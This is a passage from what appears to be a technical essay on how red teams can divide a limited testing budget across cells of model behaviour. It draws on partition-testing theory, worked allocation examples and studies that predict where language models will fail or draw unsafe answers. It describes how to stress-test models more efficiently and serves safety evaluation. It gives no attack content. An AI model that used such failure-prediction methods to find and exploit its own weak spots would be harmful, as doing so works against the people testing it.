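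The table sets these results beside the worked example. The shares flagged and the lifts follow from the published error rates and counts.

| Predictor | Units that are faulty | Units flagged | Recall | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 12,000 test cells | 0.5% | 10% | 85% | 4% | 8 |
| StarCoder2, retrained, on PrimeVul | 2.7% | 0.8% | 10% | 36% | 14 |
| LineVul from BigVul, on new Linux and Chromium code | 2.0% | 18% | 35% | 4% | 1.9 |
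| LineVul from Devign, on the same code | 2.0% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 1.0 |

Neither precision nor recall alone shows how well a predictor would guide testing. The worked example and the BigVul version of LineVul have almost the same precision, but one would be a strong guide and the other a weak one. The detector with perfect recall gives a tester no guidance at all.

F1 has a similar flaw. Lu and Lagaisse also moved detectors between the older datasets, and LineVul's F1 fell from 95 percent on the synthetic code it had trained on to 54 percent on Devign. A program that flagged every function in Devign would score higher, about 63 percent, because 46 percent of the functions are vulnerable.

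In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model got credit only if it flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one. No model did this for more than about a quarter of the pairs on any of six benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six, but on the largest it flagged both versions in 82 percent of the pairs. The models saw each function alone, and some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so the test doesn't measure what a model could find by exploring and running a whole program.

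Flagging both the vulnerable and the repaired version of code is less of a problem when a predictor guides testing than when it detects vulnerabilities, because code that has had one vulnerability may well be a good place to look for others. But such a predictor's score barely changes after a repair, so an allocator would keep sending tests to a problem that developers had already fixed.

### How much of the loss is avoidable?

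*Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports a loss of only 4 to 6 percent on unseen data, compared with more than 40 percent in the earlier results it uses as a baseline. It attributes the smaller loss to cleaner, more varied and better balanced training data, and to a model that can read longer stretches of code. Its lowest F1 on unseen data was 64.8 percent. Whether that is a good score depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test. If half are vulnerable, flagging every function scores 67 percent. Still, the small loss suggests that some of the poor results in other studies come from poor training data, which a team can improve.

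The remedy for a failing predictor also depends on whether its training data are old or its target is unfamiliar. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) examines models that identify code changes that repair security flaws. On a split by time, the F1 of one model, CodeBERT, fell from 0.88 to 0.58. The study attributes most of this decline to the later test periods having more projects absent from the model's training data and fewer known security repairs. When the models were given only the changed code, without the developers' messages, they detected almost no security repairs in unseen projects under a strict limit on false alarms. A predictor with that problem needs data from the new projects, because fresh data from the old ones would help little.

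For six small open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading the code, and tested it on projects left out of the training. It scored the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 81 to 82 percent of pairs. The models' own written verdicts did so in 50 to 57 percent, and guessing would give 50. When both versions were the same length, the classifier was still right in 78 percent of pairs, so length alone doesn't explain the result, although its signal does follow the code that repairs add. Ranking two versions of a function is easier than judging one alone, but the activations contained information that distinguished the versions, even in new projects, and the models' answers made little use of it.

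## When do concentrated tests find more than evenly spread ones?

Even a perfect ranking of cells doesn't determine how many tests each one should get. Perera and colleagues chose these numbers for BADS by trying settings in pilot runs. A body of theory on the question grew out of an argument among software testers about whether dividing up the inputs helps at all.

### Partition testing and random testing

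In partition testing, the tester sorts a program's possible inputs into groups, for example one for each feature, and runs some tests from every group. These groups correspond to a red team's cells, and a group's failure rate is the share of its inputs on which the program fails. In random testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the whole pool.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) extended earlier simulations by Duran and Ntafos and found that partition testing had only a small advantage over random testing. Most people had expected a large one, because partition testing uses knowledge of the program and random testing uses almost none. In one set-up with 25 groups, on average a tenth of the groups had failure rates near 100 percent and the rest had rates below 5 percent. One test in each group had a 93 percent chance of finding at least one failure,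 compared with 85 percent for 25 random tests. In every variation of this model, random testing was at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing.

Partition testing did clearly better than random testing only in other models, where the failures were in groups that random tests rarely hit. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing the inputs helps when the tester already has some idea where the failures are and puts more tests there. They proposed "suspicion testing", with extra tests for routines that had failed before, been changed late, or been written by the least experienced programmer. Schwa uses much the same signs.

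Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed mathematically that partition testing can do better or worse than random testing. Suppose one group holds 90 percent of the inputs and has a failure rate of 0.1, and the other group never fails. Ten random tests have a 61 percent chance of finding a failure. Splitting the tests evenly between the groups lowers the chance to 41 percent, because five of them go to the group that never fails. Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing can't do worse than random testing if all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests.

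Chen and Yu (1994) showed more generally, in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, that if each group gets tests in proportion to its size, partition testing is at least as likely to find a failure as random testing, wherever the failures are. In the example, nine tests in the large group and one in the small group have a 61.3 percent chance of finding a failure, just above the 61.1 percent for random testing. If a red team counts every cell as the same size, proportional sampling is an even split. An even split is therefore a slightly tougher baseline for a predictor to beat than a random choice of cells.

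Chen and Yu later proved that no other division gives this guarantee for every program. But Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), replying to a critic in *Proportional sampling strategy*, point out that a safe division isn't necessarily the best one. The guarantee is meant for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are, and a tester with a good predictor may do better.

A ranking of groups by failure rate is enough to justify concentrating tests on the top groups, at least if the goal is to find any failure at all. In *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of tests among groups ranked from the highest failure rate to the lowest. One division is at least as likely as another to find a failure if it gives at least as many tests to the top group, to the top two combined, to the top three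 combined, and so on. They suggest estimating the ranking for a revised program from its past failures.

Taken to its limit, this result would mean putting every test in the top group. Chan and colleagues note that testers never do this, because they want to find all the faults and the others are probably outside that group. Maximising the chance of at least one failure is the wrong goal for a red team that wants many distinct findings.

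### Why uncertainty favours spreading

Early analyses assumed that failure rates were fixed and known. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated them as uncertain and found that the earlier assumption had systematically favoured random testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to detect a fault, and splitting the inputs into k groups can make it up to k times as likely.

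An extreme case shows how the factor of k arises. Suppose there are ten groups, and one of them holds nearly all the inputs. Each group independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, in which case all its inputs fail; otherwise none do. Ten random tests nearly all land in the large group, where they all pass or all fail, so their combined chance of finding a fault is about 1 percent. Running one test in each group raises that chance to 9.6 percent.

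The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a red team is unsure of a cell's failure rate. Suppose a predictor gives a cell an expected rate of 0.05. If that is the true rate, twenty tests have a 64 percent chance of exposing a failure. But the predictor might give the same score to a cell that has a 10 percent chance of a failure rate of 0.5 and a 90 percent chance of a failure rate of zero. Twenty tests there have only a 10 percent chance of exposing a failure, and the first few tests account for nearly all of that chance. A team that treats expected rates as certain will therefore put too many tests in each cell it favours.

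### The value of one more test

Suppose a team wants to expose as many distinct failing cells as it can, and counts some failures as worse than others. A cell with failure rate θ that gets n tests has a 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ chance of producing at least one failure. If the cell's severity weight is w, the team wants to maximise the sum, over all cells, of

w(1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ)

One more test in a cell that already has n adds

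w·θ(1 − θ)ⁿ

This is the weight times the chance that the new test produces a failure and the n earlier ones did not. Each test in a cell adds less than the one before, so the team can build the best division one test at a time, giving the next test to the cell where it adds the most. The rule assumes that the team knows the rates and fixes the division in advance, and that the tests are independent and use equal shares of the budget. The best division is different if the team wants to estimate how often a model fails or to guard against an opponent who chooses where to attack.

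For example, a team might have 30 tests to divide among three cells of equal weight. In the first, the model insults a provocative user (θ = 0.5). In the second, it reveals a private address (θ = 0.05), and in the third, it gives usable help with a weapon (θ = 0.005). The table shows the chance of exposing each failure under three ways of dividing the tests.

| Tests for insults, privacy, weapons | Insults | Privacy | Weapons | Failing cells found, on average |
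|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to failure rate (27, 3, 0) | 100% | 14% | 0% | 1.14 |
| Even (10, 10, 10) | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 1.45 |
| Best (6, 24, 0) | 98% | 71% | 0% | 1.69 |

Dividing the tests in proportion to the predicted likelihood of failure does worse than spreading them evenly, even though the predictions are exactly right. The first four insult tests add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 to the expected number of cells found to fail. A fifth would add only 0.031, while a first privacy test would add 0.05. The best division therefore switches to privacy tests at that point and later adds only two more insult tests. A cell with a high failure rate is worth testing early, but a few tests will probably reveal the failure, and further tests then add little. The extra time that BADS gave its top-ranked classes brought diminishing returns for the same reason.

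Giving the most tests to the hardest cells can also be a mistake. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a language model's repeated attempts among maths, coding and proof problems. The mathematics is the same, with a solved problem in place of an exposed failure. At least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed give the hardest problems the most attempts. On problem sets that the model mostly solved, the best published rule of this kind captured at least half of the possible gain over an even split. On hard sets it captured at most 13 percent, even when given the true success rates.

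Bae also gives the best division as a formula. With r = −ln(1 − θ), and ignoring the need for whole numbers, a cell of weight 1 gets

n = ln(r/λ) / r

tests, or none if this is negative. The budget determines λ, which falls as the budget grows. In the three-cell example λ is about 0.015, so any cell with a failure rate below about 1.5 percent gets nothing. The formula gives the most tests to cells with a rate of about 4 percent, and fewer to cells that are either easier or harder to expose.

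As the budget grows, the best division gives a larger share to the harder cells. In the example, the weapons cell gets its first test when the budget reaches 53. With 500 tests, the best division is (10, 85, 405), which gives the weapons cell four fifths of the budget. This division finds 2.85 failing cells on average, compared with 2.56 for an even split.

In real programs, too, an even split loses less as the budget grows. *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (2026) compares an even split with the best division in hindsight for fuzzing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The even split reached 57 percent of the best possible result at a small budget and 84 percent at a budget twenty times as large. The advantage of guided testing over an even split also shrank as the budget grew in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), as it did when Perera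 and colleagues doubled EvoSuite's time. Guidance can therefore help most when tests are scarce, but a team with few tests also has the least chance to learn from its own results.

### Weighting by severity

The best division in the table never tests for weapons help, which few red teams would accept. If the team counts that failure as ten times as bad as the others, the first weapons test is worth 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, the same as the first privacy test. The value of further tests falls much more slowly for weapons than for privacy, so the best division becomes (4, 3, 23).

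The team gives up other findings in exchange. The chance of exposing the weapons failure rises from zero to 11 percent, but the chance of exposing the privacy failure falls from 71 to 14 percent. The team finds an average of 1.19 failing cells, fewer than with an even split, although the total weighted by severity is higher (2.17 compared with 1.89).

The division of tests is very sensitive to the severity weight. The weapons cell gets no tests at a weight of 3, ten at 5 and 23 at 10. Nobody can measure severity precisely enough to choose between 3 and 10, so it makes sense to try several weights before committing the budget. If the division changes a lot between them, the team could reserve a set number of tests for the gravest behaviours.

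An older rule uses severity without predicted failure rates. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a 1993 paper by Tsoukalas and others gave each group tests in proportion to the severity of a failure there times the chance that a random input falls in the group. This division is best for a different goal, setting the lowest possible upper limit on the harm from remaining failures when the tests have found none. If the three situations were equally common in use, the rule would give about (2.5, 2.5, 25), close to the (4, 3, 23) above.

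### When the predictions are wrong

If the weights are equal again but the predictor has swapped the rates of the privacy and weapons cells, the team follows the marginal-value rule and divides its tests (6, 0, 24). It finds 1.10 failing cells on average, fewer than the 1.45 from an even split, because it runs 24 tests on a cell that fails once in 200 tries and none on one that fails once in 20.

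Swapping insults and privacy does less damage because both cells still get some tests. The division is then (24, 6, 0), which finds 1.26 failing cells. As with missed bugs in software, the worst errors are those that leave a faulty cell with no tests.

One precaution is to divide half of the tests evenly and the other half by the marginal-value rule, taking the first half into account. This gives (5, 20, 5) if the predictions are correct and (5, 5, 20) if the privacy and weapons rates are swapped.

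| Division | Failing cells found, predictions correct | Failing cells found, privacy and weapons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 tests guided | 1.69 | 1.10 |
| 15 even, 15 guided | 1.64 | 1.29 |
| All 30 tests even | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Spreading half the budget evenly loses the team only 0.06 of a cell when the predictions are right and gains it 0.19 when they are wrong. If this swap were the only possible error, the mixed division would beat the fully guided one whenever the swap's probability was above about 23 percent. An even split would beat the fully guided division only above about 41 percent.

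A red team that sees each verdict before choosing its next test can do better than any allocation fixed in advance. If it knows the failure rates, it should test the cell with the highest rate until it finds a failure, then move to the cell with the next highest. In the example this finds 1.82 failing cells on average, because the insult cell usually takes only one or two tests, which leaves the rest for other cells. If the rates are uncertain, each clean result is also a reason to lower the estimate for that cell.

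Initial predictions still matter with this feedback. Bae tested several rules that use verdicts in this way, including Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each problem from the evidence so far and tries the problem with the highest draw. On the hardest set, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, taking the unsolved problems in turn solved 14 percent of them. Thompson sampling solved 27 percent when it started from a related model's past success rates on the same problems. Without such a prior, none of the rules Bae tested did better than taking turns.

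Bae then added noise to the prior to find out how accurate it had to be. Accuracy was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true one and 0 when the two are unrelated. The gain disappeared when the correlation fell to between 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the rule and the problem set. So a rough ranking can be good enough, but predictions made from a new problem's text, or from another model's rating of its difficulty, were close to this limit or below it on the hardest sets. They added at most 1.7 percentage points.

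The gain also nearly vanished when the checker wrongly accepted 5 percent of incorrect answers, but some gain remained when it wrongly rejected 20 percent of correct ones. In red-teaming, the equivalent of wrongly accepting an answer is a judge mistaking a harmless response for a failure, so that the team drops the cell too early. These thresholds are for maths, code and proofs, so a red team would have to measure its own.

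### How much guidance may cost

Getting predictions takes time or money that could have gone to more tests. In the three-cell example, 18 tests divided by the marginal-value rule find as many failing cells as 30 evenly spread ones. Correct predictions therefore help the team find more failures if getting them takes less time or money than running 12 tests. With predictions as bad as the privacy and weapons swap, the team would find fewer failures than with an even spread, even if getting the predictions took no time or money.

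Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, worked out a general limit in 2014. They compared random testing with an ideal guided method, which knows how to sort the inputs into groups that behave alike and tests each group exactly once. The guided method never repeats itself, but each of its tests takes c times as long because of the analysis behind it. The goal is to cover a share x of all inputs, where testing one input covers its whole group. For any program, and for x above about 63 percent, random testing gets there sooner on average if c is greater than about

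1 / (e·x(1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. For 90 percent coverage the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a guided one must take less than 41. For 99 percent the limit is about 37. Random testing covers new ground quickly at first and then mostly repeats itself, so expensive guidance is worth more to a tester who wants to be thorough.

The same pattern appears when the goal is to find errors. In one of their examples, a program has 1,000 groups of equal size, 15 of which contain an error, and each guided test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about 8 errors and guided testing 6. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and guided testing is ahead from then on.

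A tester can take advantage of this by starting with random tests and switching to guided ones once they are expected to find more per unit of time. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, simulated this hybrid and found that it did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both. The simulations also suggested that guidance may have to take considerably less time per test than the formula implies. Real guided methods are at a further disadvantage because none of them sorts inputs perfectly.

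The share of a red team's budget that goes to prediction depends on the source of the predictions. Scoring a prompt with a small classifier takes almost no compute compared with running a long automated attack, while a week of expert analysis could use up much of the budget.

In *Assessing the Cost Effectiveness of Fault Prediction in Acceptance Testing* (2013), Monden, Hayashi and colleagues predicted faults in 36 modules of a telecommunications company's software, then simulated seven ways of dividing the tests among them. They assumed that testing a module with effort t finds a(1 − exp(−bt)) faults, where a is the number of faults in the module and b is lower for larger modules. Each additional unit of effort therefore finds fewer faults, as in the marginal-value rule.

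The best of the seven strategies gave each module effort in proportion to its predicted number of faults times the logarithm of its size. With 25 percent less effort, it found as many faults as the company's actual testing. Collecting the data and building the predictor took about 6 percent of the effort, so the net saving was 19 percent.

The choice of rule mattered as much as the predictions. Multiplying predicted faults by module size, rather than by its logarithm, worked badly. One very small module had four faults, but the predictor expected fewer than one, so this rule gave it hardly any tests. All seven rules divided effort in proportion to some score, and none compared the value of one more test in each module, so a better division may have been possible with the same predictions.

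Weaker predictors often saved no effort, and some would have increased the effort needed. When Monden and colleagues doubled the total effort, dividing it by module size, without predictions, found the most faults. They studied a single system and assumed a discovery curve rather than measuring one, so the 19 percent is only a rough guide to what a company might save.

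## Can a language model's failures be predicted before testing?

A rule for dividing a budget works well only if the failure rates it starts from are accurate. In software, Schwa gives each class a defect score based on the project's version history. The equivalent for a language model is a predicted failure rate for each test cell. That prediction has to come from records of past failures, because most of the version-history data Schwa uses doesn't exist for a language model.

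### What has no counterpart in a model

A commit shows which lines a programmer changed, and often why. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Retraining can change nearly all of them at once, and comparing the old and new weights doesn't reveal which behaviours changed.

Researchers are trying to build tools that show how two language models differ, as version control does for code. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) make this comparison in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their tool learns from the internal activations of two models and lists their features, including some that belong to only one model. When it compared a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a feature in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. On artificial data with known answers, the tool found more of the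 real differences than earlier designs did, but usually raised more false alarms. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word and condenses the differences into a short list of words. Either method could suggest where to look after an update, but neither gives a failure rate.

The training data is the closest equivalent to a commit that a tester could read in advance. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting how fine-tuning will change a model before the fine-tuning is done. For one set of harmless instructions, the method predicted that fine-tuning would raise Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75 to 52.1 percent. The rate actually rose to 44.85 percent, so the method got the direction right, but the predicted increase was almost three times the actual one.

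Past red-teaming results are also weaker evidence of future failures than past bugs are of future defects, because a model's failures are partly random. A record that lists successful attacks but not the number of attempts can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Finally, repairing one failure in a model can change how it responds to other prompts. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that suppress a known jailbreak by adjusting the model's activations as it runs. The repaired model could refuse many more harmless prompts that shared wording or structure with the jailbreak, even when its score on a general knowledge test stayed almost the same.

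Retraining may have different side effects, and some repairs are more precise. The method in *Mind the Gaps* (2026) corrects a model's answer to one coding problem by changing less than 1 percent of certain neurons. On other coding problems, a standard measure of similarity to the reference answers fell by 0.1 and 2 percent for larger models and by 4 percent for a small one. After a repair, a red team therefore still can't assume that its records for neighbouring cells are accurate.

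### Predicting from a description or a prompt

Some prediction is possible without any test results. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 written descriptions of benchmarks, with the names removed, and had it predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The predictions were off by about 15 points out of 100 on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for always guessing the average score. GPT-5 was more reliable at ranking subsets of a benchmark by difficulty, which is closer to what a red team needs to allocate its budget, but a red team needs predictions for units much smaller than a benchmark.

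A single prompt's harmfulness is a poor guide to whether a model's answer will be harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 509 drew a harmful response from any model.

Five classifiers trained on prompts and real responses did much better, even though the team withheld the responses at test time. The best one flagged under 5 percent of the test cases, and those cases included 61 percent of the harmful responses, a lift of about 13. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better still, but the team didn't train one.

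A lift of 13 probably overstates how much prediction would help a red team. The prompts included ordinary chat requests, which a red team would rarely test. Many of the failures would also have appeared in the first test or two without any prediction. A harder test is whether a predictor can find failures that a first round of testing missed.

### The hidden-failure study

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran that trial with all 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark whose categories come from regulations and policies. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered every prompt 5 times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. GPT-4o-mini judged each response. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if it produced no unsafe responses in the first run and at least one in the second.

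| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in the first run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |
| Lift of the top-ranked tenth | 2.54 | 1.87 |
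| Recall of the top-ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate of unsafe responses, but they missed half of the prompts on which Qwen failed in the longer run and almost three quarters of those on which Gemma failed.

To rank the prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater turned each one into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning (an embedding) and 35 simple measures of its text, such as length and reading difficulty. They then trained a set of small decision trees to predict the results of the 5-response run. They scored each prompt with trees trained only on prompts with other intents, so that a reworded copy in the training data couldn't reveal its result. They did not use the results of the 150-response run in training.

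Among prompts with five clean results, the top-ranked tenth held 2.54 times the average share of hidden failures for Qwen (95 percent confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81) and 1.87 times for Gemma (1.34 to 2.36). So a prompt's text helps predict failures that five tests didn't expose. But a team that followed up only the top tenth would have missed about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's.

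Much simpler rules did almost as well as the trained predictor. One ranked each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and had a lift of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. Another counted how many of a prompt's 20 nearest neighbours had failed, and had lifts of 2.31 and 1.82. Broadwater and Broadwater didn't test whether the trained predictor's lead over these rules was statistically significant.

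Other signs worked for one model but not the other. The 35 text measures alone had a lift of 2.48 for Qwen but only 1.12 for Gemma. Testing the longest prompts first helped with Gemma but did worse than chance with Qwen. Similarity to known failures is therefore probably the safest starting point for a team that doesn't yet know which signs work for its model.

The study compared the top tenth with a random tenth, which is easier to beat than spreading the same number of tests evenly over all the prompts. Following up 493 prompts with 150 responses each takes about 74,000 responses, enough to give all 4,923 prompts another 15. If a prompt fails 2 percent of the time, 15 tests have a 26 percent chance of exposing the failure and 150 have a 95 percent chance. For failures this rare, an even spread would therefore find slightly more than a quarter of what 150 tests on every prompt would find,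 about the same share as the guided follow-up found. The even spread would do better if most hidden failures occurred more than 2 percent of the time, and worse if they were rarer. The ranking is informative, but running 150 tests on each top-ranked prompt may be a poor way to use it.

Each model also had its own predictor, trained and tested on AIRBench prompts under the same settings. Broadwater and Broadwater caution that the results don't show transfer to new domains, real user traffic or changed systems. They repeated the procedure with Qwen on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, where the lift ranged from 1.25 to 4.98. The highest value came from finding one of only two hidden failures, and the data were too sparse to rule out chance in any of the four comparisons.

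### Predicting the failures of a new model

A red team that receives a new model has results only from other models. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested how well such results predict a new model's failures, using 18 models and 2,664 tasks in maths, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed and sorted them into 25 groups, mainly by which models failed them. In each trial, Saban left one model out, rebuilt the groups without its results, and predicted the groups in which it would fail most of the tasks.

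Predicting from the most similar remaining model gave an average AUC of 0.88, and predicting from the five most similar gave 0.84. A majority vote of all the others gave 0.74, so knowing which tasks are hard for most models is enough to predict failures fairly well. Saban suggests that a team could use the nearest-model method without evaluating the new model at all, although finding the most similar model seems to require at least some results from the new one.

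The averages cover a wide range of results. With five similar models, the AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six commercial models but 0.51, no better than guessing, for Yi-34B, an older open model. Saban attributes the low score to missing data, because the 12 open models had results for only three of the six benchmarks.

The near-perfect scores may also be misleading. According to the study's counts, the leading models all failed about 450 of 500 basic Python exercises, which looks more like a scoring fault than a real weakness. If the same fault affected every commercial model, their failures would be very easy to predict from one another.

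The tasks measured ability rather than safety, and the models left out were in the same range of ability as the rest. Saban does not claim that groups built from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would work for a system as strong as GPT-5.

Harmful responses may carry over less well between models. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts produced a harmful response from at least one of the seven models. Of these, 159 did so with exactly one model, only 18 with all seven, and 43 with all three Gemma models but no model from another family. *CritICL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the kinds of error models make, which agree strongly between weak and strong models of the same family but much less across families. An earlier model from the same family is therefore probably the best source for a historical prior.

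### Hard tasks and bad runs

Two studies from late 2026 examine whether failure predictors learn anything beyond which tasks are difficult. Both study agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Several groups have trained predictors to estimate from part of a run whether it will fail. Their AUCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how a predictor can score this well without using any information from the run. An agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A rule that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it gives every run of a task the same score, so it can't predict which of them will fail.

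In the datasets the team studied, more than 99.93 percent of the comparisons that make up the AUC were between runs of different tasks or by different models. On one dataset, predicting failure from a task's failure rate in the model's other runs gave an AUC of 0.945. When comparing runs of the same task by the same model, predictors that read the first few steps mostly scored 0.50 to 0.55. Scores were higher for weaker models and later in a run, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns in one dataset.

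Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same with seven recent models on 500 software issues. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed an issue reached an AUC of 0.92, while predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.62. Adding information from the run to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve prediction in any of 18 set-ups.

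In a smaller trial with repeated runs of two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 53 percent of the variation in outcomes to differences between issues, 42 percent to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue, and only 4.6 percent to a model being unusually good or bad at a particular issue.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to stop a failing run early. They are less discouraging for a red team dividing its budget between cells, because the team needs to know how the cells differ in difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that such differences were more useful for allocating computing time than for stopping runs. But a plain list of past failure rates already contains much of this information, so an elaborate predictor is worth building only if it predicts failures better than that list.

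Prediction is harder where no such list exists. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUC of only about 0.60 on two datasets when they predicted from the text of the issue and the name of the software project. Difficulty ratings by the benchmark's creators, together with the subject area, gave 0.83 on a third dataset. At least for coding tasks, results from the same task are a much better guide than its text, and an expert's rating may be a reasonable substitute for those results.

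### Errors in the training labels

In red-teaming, the labels used to train a failure predictor usually come from an automated judge. The hidden-failure study checked its judge by having one of its two authors grade 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The author and the judge agreed on 80 percent of them. The judge flagged 90 responses as failures, including 17 that the author did not consider failures, and did not flag 23 of the 96 that the author did.

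A missed failure trains the predictor to rate a risky prompt as safe, and a false alarm does the reverse. The 20 percent error rate can't apply to the whole experiment, though, because this sample contains far more flagged responses than a random one would. The judge flagged 45 percent of the responses in the sample, compared with 7.5 percent of Qwen's responses and 0.6 percent of Gemma's overall.

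Even a very low judge error rate matters when each prompt gets 150 responses, because a single false alarm makes a safe prompt count as a hidden failure. If Gemma always responded safely to the prompts that passed the first five tests, a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 3,900 at random would still produce as many hidden failures as the study found. For Qwen, the rate would be one in 860. A check of 200 responses can't rule out error rates that low.

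Random errors would be spread evenly over the ranking and pull the lift towards 1, so they can't explain a lift of 2.54. Systematic errors could explain it, because the same judge labelled both the training data and the 150-response run. If the judge tends to label a certain kind of safe answer as a failure, the predictor will learn to rank prompts that draw such answers near the top, and the judge will then mislabel those answers in the run too. The classifier in Wan and colleagues' comparison that flagged refusals mentioning bombs would have this effect.

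Other judges make different errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels for 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful responses, while three general chat models caught between 6 and 65 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,442 human-verified labels, reports that automated judges substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed. For one group of attacks on agents, Saban found that the judge marked 73 to 100 percent of runs as successful, depending on the model, although the record of the agents' actions showed no successes.

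Human labels are also imperfect. Two people labelled the same 1,050 responses for Mishra and colleagues, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. Which responses a predictor classifies as failures therefore depends partly on who labelled its training data.

A red team can reduce the risk of circular confirmation by having people, or a different judge, check the failures it finds using its predictor. It can also measure how much label errors affect the predictor by corrupting known shares of the labels, retraining the predictor and recording how far its performance falls, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did.

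## Does guided allocation find more failures for the same budget?

In experiments on language models, guided allocation has usually found more failures than random or evenly spread testing, sometimes several times as many. The gain is much smaller when repeats of the same failure are counted only once, and only part of the gain comes from prediction. Most of these methods start with a rough estimate for each cell and correct it as verdicts arrive, so a bad prediction does less lasting harm than in BADS, which sets the whole allocation in advance.

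### Mixing a prediction with results

Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each cell and narrows it with every verdict. The usual way to represent the range is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b). After F failures and C clean results in a cell,

a = 1 + F

b = 1 + C

Before any tests, both numbers are 1 and every failure rate is equally plausible. To choose the next test, the rule draws one value at random from each cell's distribution, multiplies it by the cell's severity weight if there is one, and tests the cell with the highest product. The rule keeps exploring cells with few results because their distributions are wide and sometimes produce high values. High values become rare once a cell has many clean results.

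A prediction enters the formula as a few imaginary results. If the predictor gives a cell a failure rate of p, then

a = 1 + λp + F

b = 1 + λ(1 − p) + C

where λ is the number of real tests the prediction is worth. With λ = 2, a cell with a predicted rate of 0.9 starts with a mean of 0.70, and one with a predicted rate of 0.1 starts at 0.30. Four clean results bring the first down to 0.35, and four failures bring the second up to 0.65, so real evidence soon outweighs a wrong prediction.

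Without predictions, every cell starts with a mean of 0.5, which is far too high for most red-teaming. On the grid of 12,000 cells, the rule would try nearly every cell once before returning to any that had given a clean result. This nearly even split would use more than half of the 20,000 attempts. A large grid therefore needs a prediction, or at least a more realistic starting mean.

### Fifty trials of an airline agent

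The fullest test of this method is *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, by Priyanath Maji and Spandan Ghose Chowdhury. They tested the reliability of a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o in 70 airline scenarios, such as changing a flight or cancelling a booking. A second copy of GPT-4o played the customer, and there was no attacker. The agent failed a trial if its actions and the final state of the booking system didn't match a reference answer.

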